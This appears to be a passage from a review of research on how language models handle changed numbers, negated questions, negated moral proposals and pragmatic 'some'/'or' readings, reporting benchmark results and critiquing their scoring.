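Tang and colleagues also found that the model marks a removed object as gone everywhere, not just from the box named in the text. This never caused an error in the original test, because no two boxes held the same kind of object. They therefore put a pill in each of two boxes, removed one, and asked about the other box. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When an object was removed and then put in another box, the error rates were 62% and 1%, so the larger model handled the order of events much better.

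*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) reports that older models also tend to fail after a certain number of changes. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track, especially when they reasoned step by step.

### Changed numbers in fact-checking

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, changed numbers in real claims that fact-checkers had rated as true or false. They left the accompanying evidence as it was and asked models whether each edited claim was true. They used six kinds of edit:

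- writing the number in words
- rounding it and adding "about"
- giving a range
- replacing it with a random number of the same length
- putting a minus sign before a percentage
- hiding the digits behind "#" signs

The first three each had two versions, one that kept a true claim true and one that made it false. For example, "25 percent" became "between 20 and 30 percent" or "between 30 and 40 percent". To make a claim false in words, they first raised the number by 10%.

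They compare accuracy on the edited claims with accuracy on the original true claims. By this measure, GPT-5 improved by 16 points when the range excluded the correct number, but only because it was more likely to answer "false" than "true". Comparing the two versions of an edit avoids this problem. The table below, calculated from their results, shows the percentage of originally true claims that each model called false.

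| Model | Unedited | Same number in words | Number raised 10%, in words | Range includes the number | Range excludes the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 86% | 27% | 92% |
| o3 | 24% | 23% | 85% | 22% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 17% | 20% | 84% | 56% | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 14% | 69% | 30% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 7% | 57% | 20% | 75% |

GPT-5 and o3 clearly distinguished correct numbers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the most wrong ranges, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones, so part of its success came from a general tendency to reject ranges.

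The scores for slightly raised numbers also depend on how strict a fact-checker should be. In one case, a model dismissed the difference between $300,000 in the evidence and $330,000 in the edited claim as minor, as some people would. When the prompt included examples of edited claims, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B caught 90% of the raised numbers, up from 78%. But its accuracy on unedited true claims fell from 86% to 71%, so the examples had also made it more likely to say "false".

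Aarnes and Setty report that accuracy fell by up to 62 points, even for leading models. The largest drops were on claims with hidden digits or minus signs, where the answer key is the most doubtful. GPT-5 called only 20% of the claims with hidden digits false. But a claim that revenue was "####### dollars" is incomplete rather than false, and the models could not answer "unknown". Models often took the minus signs for typing errors, and the minus-sign results come from only 51 claims.

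## Negated questions that receive the original answer

Swaps and changed numbers alter the text, whereas negation alters the question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Jongwook Yoon, Jongwon Lim and colleagues at Seoul National University added "not" to questions and kept everything else the same. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should name another city when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", but models often answered "Madrid" again.

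Language models sometimes miss the "not", but it is hard to say how often, because a person might also answer "Madrid" to such an odd question.

### The questions and the scores

The researchers made 105,048 question pairs from six existing collections. PopQA and RippleEdits cover real facts, such as a footballer's occupation. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds cover invented people, with documents to consult. GQA and PTR contain questions about pictures, such as what colour a shirt is. A program inserted the negation in up to four ways: "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means".

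The main score, the answer change rate, is the share of a model's correct answers to the original questions that changed when the questions were negated. Leaving out questions the model first got wrong makes sense, because a model that doesn't know the capital of Spain can't show that it is excluding Madrid. Category preservation is the share of changed answers that are of the right type, such as a city when the question is about a capital.

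GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the models tested, judged whether two answers meant the same thing. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 96% of decisions on a sample of another model's answers, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the results.

| Model | Right on the original | Changed its answer | New answer of the right type | Range of change rates across collections |
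|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% | 13.5–43.3% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% | 14.1–66.4% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% | 30.5–65.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% | 31.1–58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% | 31.6–61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% | 24.5–66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% | 34.9–73.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% | 42.9–77.5% |

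Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo 3-7B don't process pictures, so their averages cover only four collections. On those four, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 42.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 54.8%, both still well above Llama's 28.9%.

The new answers were nearly always of the right type, but the researchers did not check whether they were correct. Any city other than Madrid is a correct answer to the question about Spain. But if a person has two occupations and the model names the second one after "not", the answer is wrong, yet the test counts it as a success. The researchers guarded against this in PhantomWiki by keeping only questions with a single answer.

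Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident of it, as measured by the probability they gave it. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) had found a similar pattern in trivia questions about a passage, where models repeated well-known answers more often than obscure ones. For example, one passage describes Jimi Hendrix setting fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival, and Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" when asked who did *not* set fire to his guitar there. Llama-3.1-8B's repetition score was 31 points higher for the most popular quarter of answers than for the least popular quarter. Part of this gap may exist because the model knew more of the popular answers, since the score counts repetitions as a share of all questions, including those it got wrong.

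In the test by Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer after negation for 39% of the questions it answered correctly in their original form. In the October 2026 study, it did so for 71%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the questions, and perhaps on the prompt, so neither figure measures how often the model ignores "not" in general.

### Whether "Madrid" could be a sensible reply

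"What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers, but none would be much use to the person asking. Someone who received this question in a message might reasonably take the "not" for a slip or a trick and answer "Madrid". Grice held that listeners assume a speaker has some purpose, and they may find a slip more plausible than a wish to hear the name of any other city. This explanation also fits the link with confidence, because a slip is easier to correct when the reader is surer of the intended question and its answer.

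The study does not rule this out, because it did not measure how people would answer the negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions for grammar and clarity, but it was instructed not to judge "pragmatic plausibility" or reject a question for being unusual in ordinary conversation. Three authors then checked 240 questions by the same criteria.

The paper also prints the judge's prompts but not those for the models under test, and it doesn't give the reasoning settings for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. Both could affect the results a great deal. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana report that prompts which warn about negation or give the model a persona raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17% and accuracy on one kind of negated item by up to 25.14%. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B repeated its correct answer on 46.9% of questions, compared with 17.4% for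 a version trained to reason at greater length. If the October 2026 study ran its two closed models without reasoning, their scores may be a poor guide to how they perform with it.

Other results are harder to explain as politely correcting a slip. Kim and colleagues also asked their questions as multiple choice, with one wrong option (Hendrix) and three correct ones. Exam questions often ask which option is *not* something, so a "not" there is unlikely to look like a slip. Llama-3.1-8B picked the original answer for 71% of the questions it had got right without the "not", and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so for 35%. Zhou and colleagues used unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which some models completed with "bird". On the negated sentences, six open models preferred the correct ending over the wrong one only 45% to 58% of the time. These models are older or smaller than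 GPT-5.6 Luna, but their errors show that the failure can occur even when the question isn't strange.

In the October 2026 study, each model tended to fall back on a favourite answer when a question contained "not", such as "Paris" for capitals. Models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their favourite. Gemma 3-12B, for example, changed its answer in 34.2% of these cases and in 53.2% of the others. This is some evidence against the idea that the models took "not" for a slip, because a reader who did so would have no reason to treat Paris differently from Madrid. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the researchers identified each favourite from the same answers to negated questions. An answer that a model often repeats is therefore more likely to be counted as its favourite.

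A clearer request would remove much of this ambiguity. "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" is hard to read as a wording mistake, so a model that answered "Madrid" would clearly have failed.

### "Is it incorrect" and "Is it not correct"

The wording of a negation can matter as much as its presence. In July 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compared two ways of negating the same question. For example, a model reads that Savir must be at a party and is then asked whether it is incorrect, or whether it is not correct, that Savir will probably be there. Logically, the answer to both is no. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) calls negation with a prefix such as "in-" affixal and negation with "not" sentential.

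Averaged over 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". The gap was much larger for some of the strongest models.

| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
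| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.9% | 56.0% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly answered the negated yes/no questions as though the "not" made no difference. It scored 17.5%, far below what guessing would give. If it had repeated its answers to the questions without any negation, it would have scored roughly 10%.

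The original answer may be the right answer to the negated question. A lawyer who asks a witness "Is it not correct that you were there?" expects a yes if the witness was there. The benchmark's paper notes this ambiguity, and to avoid it, Kim and colleagues wrote their yes/no questions in the form "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?" instead of "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?"

But a request for agreement doesn't fully explain the results. "Does it not follow that…?" lowered accuracy to 29.2%, while accuracy for "Is it not probable that…?", which could also invite agreement, was 56.5%, about the same as for questions with "false" or "incorrect". The study had no human baseline, and it turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level wherever the model allowed. Two wordings with the same literal content can therefore produce very different scores, but the lower score doesn't necessarily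 reflect a misunderstanding. The same caution applies to moral questions with "not".

### How "not" changes the answer inside Gemma

The October 2026 study looked inside four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, to see what happens when a model does change its answer. It mainly measured the model's preference between the new answer ("Paris") and the original one ("Madrid"). In the figures below, 0% means an intervention left this preference as it was under negation, and 100% means it fully restored the preference the model had without the "not".

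The researchers first used activation patching to trace how the "not" affects the final position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They replaced only the information that attention carried from one group of words to another. In layers 8 to 11, replacing what passed from "not" to words such as "the capital of" moved the model's preference by 15.1%. In layers 22 to 25, replacing what those words passed to the final position moved it by 21.9%, and replacing what the remaining words passed there had an equal effect. Replacing what passed directly from "not" to the final position moved it by only 1.3%.

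Gemma therefore seems to combine "not" with the relation in the question first and pass the result on later. Each figure comes from a separate intervention, so the figures don't prove that all the information follows a single path. But *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports the same order for Gemma-3 and Qwen3.

Adding "not" changed Gemma's internal values at the final position in a similar way across questions. The average cosine similarity between each question's change and the mean change reached 0.85. Subtracting the mean change from the model's values on negated questions restored the original answer in 48.6% of cases at the most effective layer. So the mean change appears to carry a general signal to give a different answer, and the later layers determine which one.

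In a comparison of four models at fixed layers, the evidence for such a shared signal was strong only for Gemma.

| Model | Original answer without the intervention | Original answer after subtracting the mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |

This experiment did not use Llama's best layer, but another experiment at an earlier layer still produced the original answer in only 21.3% of cases.

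The signal causes several changes in Gemma's later layers. Some attention heads normally carry information from "Spain" to the final position, which helps the model produce "Madrid". Under negation, these heads attend less to such words. In one head, the share of attention on them fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the researchers restored the outputs of the five heads whose attention had changed most, the preference moved 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% when they restored random heads.

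Other heads attend more to "the capital of". The researchers conclude that these heads keep the answer within its category, because their outputs support many cities at once. The evidence for this role is weaker. They say that removing such outputs makes answers across the category less likely, but when they removed the output of one of these heads, the original answer became more likely and the alternative less likely. This head seems more likely to help suppress the original answer.

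Finally, a small set of neurons (single units within the MLP blocks) mainly makes the original answer less likely, but also favours particular alternatives. Restoring 256 of these neurons to their values without the "not" moved the preference by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. When the researchers doubled the change in these neurons, the original answer typically became about 4,000 times less likely, and the alternative about three times less likely. The neurons tend to favour the same few candidates in a category whatever the original answer was, which would explain why "Paris" turns up so often.

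Restoring the five heads and the 256 neurons together moved the preference by 35.2%, so other parts of the model must carry much of the effect of "not".

### Why the change sometimes fails

When Gemma repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. In the head described above, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 38.1% to 17.2%, compared with a fall from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma did not repeat its answer. The researchers then artificially strengthened the changes in 606 question pairs, made from 268 different questions, in which Gemma had answered the original correctly and repeated that answer when the question was negated. Doubling the change in the neurons reduced repetitions from 100% to 58.6%. Blocking what five heads carried from words such as "Spain" reduced them only to 94.9%, and doing both reduced them to 57.6%.

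This supports the claim that a stronger correction can fix some errors. The researchers also suggest that the correction is too weak because the original answer starts with stronger support, but their test did not support this explanation. They measured how much the selected heads contributed to the original answer when the question had no "not". In Gemma and the three other models, the contribution was no larger for questions the model later got wrong than for those it got right. Models are more likely to repeat the original answer when they are more confident in it, but stronger retrieval by these heads does not seem to be the reason.

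Zhou and colleagues instead attributed these errors to attention heads in the later layers that promote the original answer. In their tests, adding "not" shifted the model towards the correct answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the original answer often remained more likely. They concluded that models handle negation mainly by building a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" leads to "solid". They found signs of this in more than 80% of examples, and signs of the model suppressing the negated idea in more than 30%.

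Both accounts can be true. A model may form a new concept for "not a gas" because the phrase points to a small set of opposites, but give a default answer for "not the capital of Spain" because that phrase points to no particular city. In both studies, the "not" had an effect inside the model that didn't show in its final answer.

### The comparison with people

The October 2026 study contrasts this mechanism with research on people. According to the study, that research suggests that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. Someone reading "The flower is not yellow" would first picture a yellow flower and then one of another colour. A model instead suppresses the original answer and promotes a favourite.

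That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because people appear to suppress the negated idea as well. *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* (Beltrán, Liu and de Vega, 2021) reviews experiments in which people read a sentence and then respond to a word from it. After reading that Maria bakes bread but no cookies, participants were slower to recognize "cookies" than "bread". In some studies the difference appeared only after about a second, as if readers first had the negated idea in mind and then suppressed it. In the two-step theory of negation, people suppress the negated idea and then replace it.

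The evidence from humans is also mixed. Some experiments found no suppression of the negated idea, and in others the context kept it active. *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation* cites findings that people don't always have to picture the negated situation first.

Gemma may still differ from people in a narrower way. Its choice of a replacement seems to depend too little on which answer it has to avoid, while a person who knows that Paris is the capital of France would presumably not offer it as a city that isn't the capital. The experiments described by Beltrán and colleagues mostly measure how easily people recognize or remember negated words, or how their brains and muscles respond to negated actions. They don't ask people to name an alternative, so they don't test this difference.

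### Training a model to make a stronger correction

The researchers used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change in these scores that "not" already causes and enlarges it:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

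With β = 1, the target is the model's existing behavior under negation. The method uses the smallest β, up to 20, that puts another answer ahead of the original by at least as much as the original had led the second-ranked answer.

Suppose the model gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 4 without "not". With "not", the scores are 7 and 5, so "Madrid" still leads. Tripling the change (β = 3) gives target scores of 1 and 7, and "Paris" leads by 6. If the model had been less sure without "not", scoring "Madrid" 6 and "Paris" 4, the same change would have given 3 and 5. "Paris" would already lead by the required 2, so β would stay at 1. A more confident original answer therefore needs a larger correction.

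During training, the model learns to match the target scores on negated questions, and a penalty discourages any change on the original questions. The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on PopQA, where its answer change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table compares the results on the other five collections with those of three standard methods. "Variety" is 100% minus the share of the most frequent answer in each category, and "general ability" is the average score on four unrelated benchmarks.

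| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right type | Variety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specific alternative, and the model came to rely on a few stock answers. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less likely, and direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer an alternative to it. Both methods made the model drop its original answer, but nearly half of its new answers were of the wrong type. ALiT has an advantage over all three methods because it kept the answers' type and most of their variety.

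The overall change rate of 85% or more is inconsistent with the paper's figures for two groups that together include every question, because both groups' rates are below 70%. The paper reports that ALiT raised the change rate from 34.2% to 40.2% for questions whose original answer was also the model's favourite under negation, and from 53.2% to 67.1% for all other questions. It doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the group figures are right, ALiT did little for questions where the model's favourite was the answer to avoid.

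The tests also can't show whether the model learned what "not" applies to. The same program wrote the negated questions for all six collections, and in every pair the answer was supposed to change. A model could score well by avoiding its first choice whenever a question contains a negation. To rule that out, the tests would need negations that leave the answer unchanged, as in "What is the capital of Spain, not Portugal?", where the answer is still "Madrid".

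## Moral questions asked with and without "not"

The question about Spain has a factual answer, but many moral questions have no agreed one. Researchers can still check whether a model judges an act the same way when a proposal to do it becomes a proposal not to do it. Elkins and Chun did this in two audits in January 2026, testing 23 models in *Syntactic Framing Fragility* and 16 in the second audit.

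In both audits, answers differed greatly between the two kinds of proposal, especially for small open models. But much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers scored the answers.

The audits used the same 14 dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, business, law, the military, education and science. In one, a doctor must decide whether to give the only dose of a drug to a young father in prison or to the doctor's own elderly uncle. In another, a police officer considers planting evidence against someone the officer believes is guilty. Each model received four differently worded proposals for each dilemma, 30 times each, for a total of 1,680 replies. Each reply had to give "agree" or "disagree", then some ratings, then a paragraph of reasons.

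The audits are not independent evidence. The scores in their original versions match for many models, such as 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the audits probably share much of their data.

### Putting the answers on one scale

Agreeing that someone should rob a store supports the robbery, while agreeing that they should not rob it opposes the robbery. To compare the two, the researchers reversed the answers to proposals containing "not":

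- without "not", "agree" counts as endorsing the act
- with "not", "disagree" counts as endorsing the act

In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he knows of a store that would be easy to rob. The table shows the percentage of replies in the second audit that counted as endorsing the robbery.

| Proposal | Counts as endorsing | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
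|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery." | Agree | 25% | 40% | 52% |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery." | Disagree | 41% | 98% | 100% |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store." | Agree | 20% | 44% | 100% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." | Disagree | 50% | 0% | 98% |

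The second audit summarizes such results with the Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI):

NSI = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

The two rates come from the four proposals for one dilemma, and a model's overall score is its average across dilemmas. A score of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means the model went from never endorsing the act to always endorsing it. Treated as a single model, the US models in the table would have an NSI of 0.98 − 0 = 0.98 for the robbery. Elkins and Chun use the same formula in the larger audit but call it the Syntactic Variation Index.

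### What the audits found

The average score in the larger audit was 0.52. It was 0.36 for both the US and the Chinese commercial models and 0.81 for the small open models. The table shows how often each group's answers counted as endorsing the act, averaged over all 14 dilemmas.

| Models | "Should do it" | "Should not do it" | "Should reach the goal even if it means doing it" | "Should not reach the goal if it means doing it" |
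|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese commercial (7) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| US commercial (8) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Small open (8) | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The three groups of models endorsed the acts about equally often when the proposal was to do them. Adding "not" barely changed the Chinese models' average but raised the open models' average from 0.29 to 0.80. Elkins and Chun conclude that the open models respond to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". They think commercial models do better because their makers invest more in alignment.

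In the revised version of the second audit, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest observed scores, at 0.18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. All 16 models scored higher than random variation would predict. Chance alone pushes the score above zero because the formula takes the largest of several differences. With 30 replies per proposal, a model that endorsed the act half the time regardless of wording would score about 0.19. This chance score is lower for models with firmer opinions. After a correction for chance, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell to 0.07, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.36.

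The scores were high for the robbery and for firing on a building that probably has civilians inside, but close to zero for whether to break a patient's confidentiality after he describes plans to assault someone. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* offers a likely explanation. In its tests, the form of the question mattered most when a model was close to undecided and hardly mattered when it strongly favored one answer.

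### Disagreeing with everything

A model that answers "disagree" to every proposal has an endorsement rate of 0 for the two proposals without "not" and 1 for the two with it, so its NSI is 1, the worst possible score. The open model OLMo-3-7B scored 1.00 in the larger audit, the score this bias would produce.

The small open models as a group also leaned towards "disagree". They disagreed with 71% of the "should" proposals and 80% of the "should not" proposals, as calculated from their endorsement rates. These figures could mean that the models ignore "not", prefer the word "disagree", or tend to reject whatever someone proposes.

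The order of the options could also contribute, because the prompt always listed "agree" first and "disagree" second. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* asked models whether they approved of an act and, separately, whether they opposed it, without using "not" in either question. A consistent model should say yes to one and no to the other. When "yes" came first in the list of options, Claude Haiku 4.5 said "no" to about 87% of the questions. Nearly half of its bias came from a preference for the option listed last, and the rest from a preference for the word "no". Its high score in the audits may therefore have little to do with negation.

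Disagreeing with both "should" and "should not" can also be consistent. Someone may think that a parent in poverty is free to take a well-paid job at a weapons maker but has no duty to. That person would reject both "They should take the job" and "They should not take the job", and would get an NSI of 1 even though this opinion is stable and ordinary. The researchers chose dilemmas without an obvious answer, where such opinions are likely. They acknowledge in the revised second audit that the proposals are not strictly logically equivalent.

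The 0.97 for the compound proposals is even harder to interpret. Across all dilemmas, the open models disagreed with proposals like "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" 97% of the time, and with the versions without "not" 54% of the time. If the models had simply ignored the "not", the two rates should have been about the same, so the word had a large effect. A model may have rejected the proposal about the daughter because it recommends leaving a child without surgery, without thinking that her parents should rob the store to pay for it.

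The open models' answers about the robbery are mostly consistent with support for saving the daughter. They nearly always rejected the two proposals with "not" and accepted the one about saving her even if it means robbery. The models disagreed only on the plain proposal to rob the store.

### What people found in the written reasons

The models' reasons could help settle what "disagree" meant, but in the larger audit, Elkins and Chun counted only the agree/disagree field in their main analysis. They mention that "should not" may prompt different reasoning because it suggests that someone has considered the act, but they did not test whether a model that answered "disagree" to a "should not" statement actually supported the act.

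In the revised second audit, people read a sample of the replies. The reasons contradicted the decision in 13% of them. The agree/disagree field overstated endorsement by 38%. Of the replies to the compound negation that were counted as endorsements, 45.6% contained reasons against the act or a refusal to judge it.

The readers found that models actually endorsed the act in 32% to 36% of replies to negated proposals, with little difference between open and commercial models. The gap in the larger audit, where open models scored 0.80 and US commercial models 0.40 under a simple "not", is therefore poor evidence that open models are more willing to support robbery or planted evidence. Average endorsement under negation also looks only slightly higher than the 25% to 31% for the plain proposals, although the figures for plain proposals still come from the agree/disagree field.

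The readers confirmed that some models did change their judgement with the wording, and averages can stay similar when judgements change in opposite directions. But the scores from 0.18 to 0.71 are still based on the agree/disagree field, so they don't measure how much each model's judgement really changes.

In July 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* still cited the second audit's uncorrected figures for open models, reporting that they endorse "prohibited actions" 77% of the time with a simple "not" and 100% of the time with the compound wording. The word "prohibited" is also misleading, because the models were judging a proposal about someone else and nobody had forbidden them to do anything. The audits therefore don't show that a model would ignore an instruction containing "not".

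### What "no" means after a negative

A yes or no answer to a question containing "not" can also be ambiguous. If one person says "They should not rob the store" and another replies "No", the reply may mean "No, they shouldn't" or "No, you're wrong". Goodhue and Wagner, in *Intonation, yes and no*, describe "yes" and "no" as interchangeable in English after a negative sentence, since either can convey a positive or a negative response. Speakers can make the meaning clearer with intonation, which a written answer lacks.

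The audits partly avoided this ambiguity by asking for "agree" or "disagree". "Disagree" should refer to the proposal, but a model may still use it to object to the robbery, as a person answering quickly might. The contradictions between decisions and reasons suggest that this happens, though they could have other causes.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested the yes/no problem on eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They used up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and asked both plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). In one condition, the model had to begin with yes or no and continue with a full sentence. They scored the first word by always counting "yes" as affirming the judgement named in the question, and had another model classify the sentence.

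The first word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The judgement in the sentences, however, stayed much the same. Across the stories, these sentences had a median correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement) with answers in which the model could write any sentence. The correlation between the first words and their sentences was only 0.67.

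Even within English, the right way to score "yes" depended on how the question was worded. After "Don't you think…?", the models' yes or no followed the fixed rule in 99% of replies on average. After "Do you not agree…?" or "Do you not oppose…?", only 22% of replies followed it, because "yes" usually confirmed the negative, as in "Yes, I do not agree". A researcher who applied the rule to the first word alone would have recorded most of those judgements backwards.

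The 31% can't be used to correct the audits' results, because this experiment asked questions, while the audits used statements and different answer words. The classifier may also have made errors, although two other models and human readers in four languages each agreed with it on more than 95% of the replies they checked. Even so, the experiment shows that a model's moral judgement can stay the same while its one-word answer appears to reverse.

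Changing the answer options can remove the ambiguity. Huang and colleagues also asked models to choose between letters that each stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". These choices agreed closely with the answers models wrote in their own words, even after negative questions. The options still need to appear in both orders. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices.

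### Whether reasoning first helps

The first version of the larger audit reports that asking models to reason step by step substantially reduced the effect of wording. The prompt told models to "think through the ethical considerations" first, but the required format put the decision before the reasons. Unless a model reasoned separately before replying, it gave its decision before doing any of this reasoning.

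Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model gives better evidence. With reasoning, the average swing fell from 0.48 to 0.23 for Grok 4.1 and from 0.39 to 0.32 for Kimi K2. But the versions may differ in other ways, and reasoning made the swing larger in some dilemmas. In their revised paper, Elkins and Chun therefore describe reasoning as a conditional remedy.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also found that reasoning had mixed effects. It greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no". In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the preference for the second option but left the preference for a particular answer word. When asked for a low level of reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 did none in 96.5% of cases.

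### What this means for someone seeking advice

A person already leaning against an act may ask "Shouldn't I report him?" or "Should I not report him?" without noticing the difference. If the model's judgement follows the wording, two people in the same situation could get opposite advice. They might have little reason to doubt that advice, because participants in *A moral Turing test* often had trouble telling a model's moral justifications from a person's.

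The more common danger may be a misunderstood first word. Someone who asks "Should I not report him?" and reads only "No" can't tell whether the answer is for or against reporting him. The next sentence will usually make this clear, but software that stores only the yes or no will lose that explanation. The audits recommend asking about both the act and its negation and sending conflicting answers to a person for review. That would catch real reversals, but it would also flag every case in which the model treats either choice as acceptable.

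Asking what the person should do and letting the model answer in its own words avoids most of these problems. When *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* did this, 97.5% of more than 23,000 replies committed to one course of action. Two models classified the replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply.

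## How reasoning changes the reading of "some" and "or"

In the moral audits, it was unclear how to interpret a model's "disagree". Edits that introduce "some" and "or" add another problem, because people don't agree on the correct answer. In the fruit conversation, changing "all" to "some", or "and" to "or", makes "no" correct only on the pragmatic reading.

PragWorld scores both kinds of edit by that reading, although Vashistha and colleagues acknowledge that the original sentence with "all" implies the edited one with "some". The same choice arose for "either … or" in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two collections of sentences paired with logical formulas. The researchers always interpret the phrase as "one but not both", but they flag each of these sentences as ambiguous so that others can choose differently.

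### The case for each answer key

A pragmatic answer key suits everyday conversation, where someone told that some of the tests failed will feel misled on learning that they all did. A literal key suits a reader who must conclude only what strictly follows from the text, such as a lawyer summarizing a witness statement.

People differ in which reading they choose. Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, asked Belgian students whether 20 sentences such as "Some oaks are trees" were true or false. In their first experiment, 45% of the students consistently answered "false" (the pragmatic reading), 34% consistently answered "true" (the literal reading), and 21% switched between the two. In a second experiment with the same sentences and other students, the shares were 71%, 18% and 12%. Scoring answers by either reading alone would therefore count many competent speakers as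 wrong.

A person who accepts "Some oaks are trees" as true may still notice that it is odd to say. Barbet and Thierry (2016) note in *Some Alternatives?* that some adults tolerate such sentences more than others do. Kou and colleagues cite research in which children accepted such sentences as true but chose the middle rating when they had three to choose from.

How people read "or" can also depend on the setting, including the other sentences in a test. According to *C-Command in the Grammars of Children with High Functioning Autism*, adults normally reject "Every child took a tiger or a dinosaur" if one child took both, but accept it when the speaker is placing a bet or is uncertain. *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to infer "not both" from "or" if they also saw sentences with "either … or".

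### What the speaker knows

In *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*, Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues (2021) describe an easily overlooked step in the inference from "some" to "not all". Let p be the statement that Lucas put all of the apples in the kitchen, and let B(p) mean that Ben believes p.

- Ben said "some" when he could have said "all", so he does not believe that it was all of them: ¬B(p).
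- Ben knows one way or the other: B(p) or B(¬p).
- Ben therefore believes that it was not all of them: B(¬p).

Unless a listener assumes that Ben knows whether it was all of them, the listener can conclude only that Ben doesn't believe it was, perhaps because he never checked. In a card game with four hearts face up and two cards face down, a player can properly say "Some of the cards are hearts" without suggesting that either hidden card is from another suit.

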